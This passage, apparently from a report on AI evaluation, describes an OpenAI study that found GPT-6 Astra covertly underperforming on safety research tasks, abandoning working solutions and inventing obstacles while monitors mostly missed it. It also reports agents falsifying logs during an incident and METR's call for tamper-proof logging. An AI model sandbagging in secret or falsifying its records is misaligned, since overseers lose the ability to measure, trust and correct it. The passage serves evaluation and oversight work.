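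A year later OpenAI found that one of its models did underperform. In *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (2026), it reported that staff had seen GPT-6 Astra abandon working solutions and invent obstacles. The company then gave the model matched coding tasks, described as either safety research or capabilities research. Astra completed about 10% of the graded items under the safety description and about 16% under the capabilities description. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, had shown essentially no gap.

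The drop was associated with the model's ethical doubts about tasks such as teaching other models to evade monitors. OpenAI thinks an open refusal would arguably have been right in many of these cases. But Astra did not refuse openly, and the company's monitors mostly missed what it was doing. A tester who saw only the 10% would have concluded that the model was bad at the work, even though it could do considerably better. OpenAI found the gap by comparing matched tasks, a method outside evaluators could also use if developers gave them enough access.

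Evaluators also depend on logs of what a model did, and OpenAI's agents falsified parts of their logs during the Hugging Face incident. METR argued in October that developers should protect logging tools as carefully as their most sensitive security systems. At a minimum, that means storing the logs where the agents can't change them and giving the outside evaluator a copy that the company can't change.
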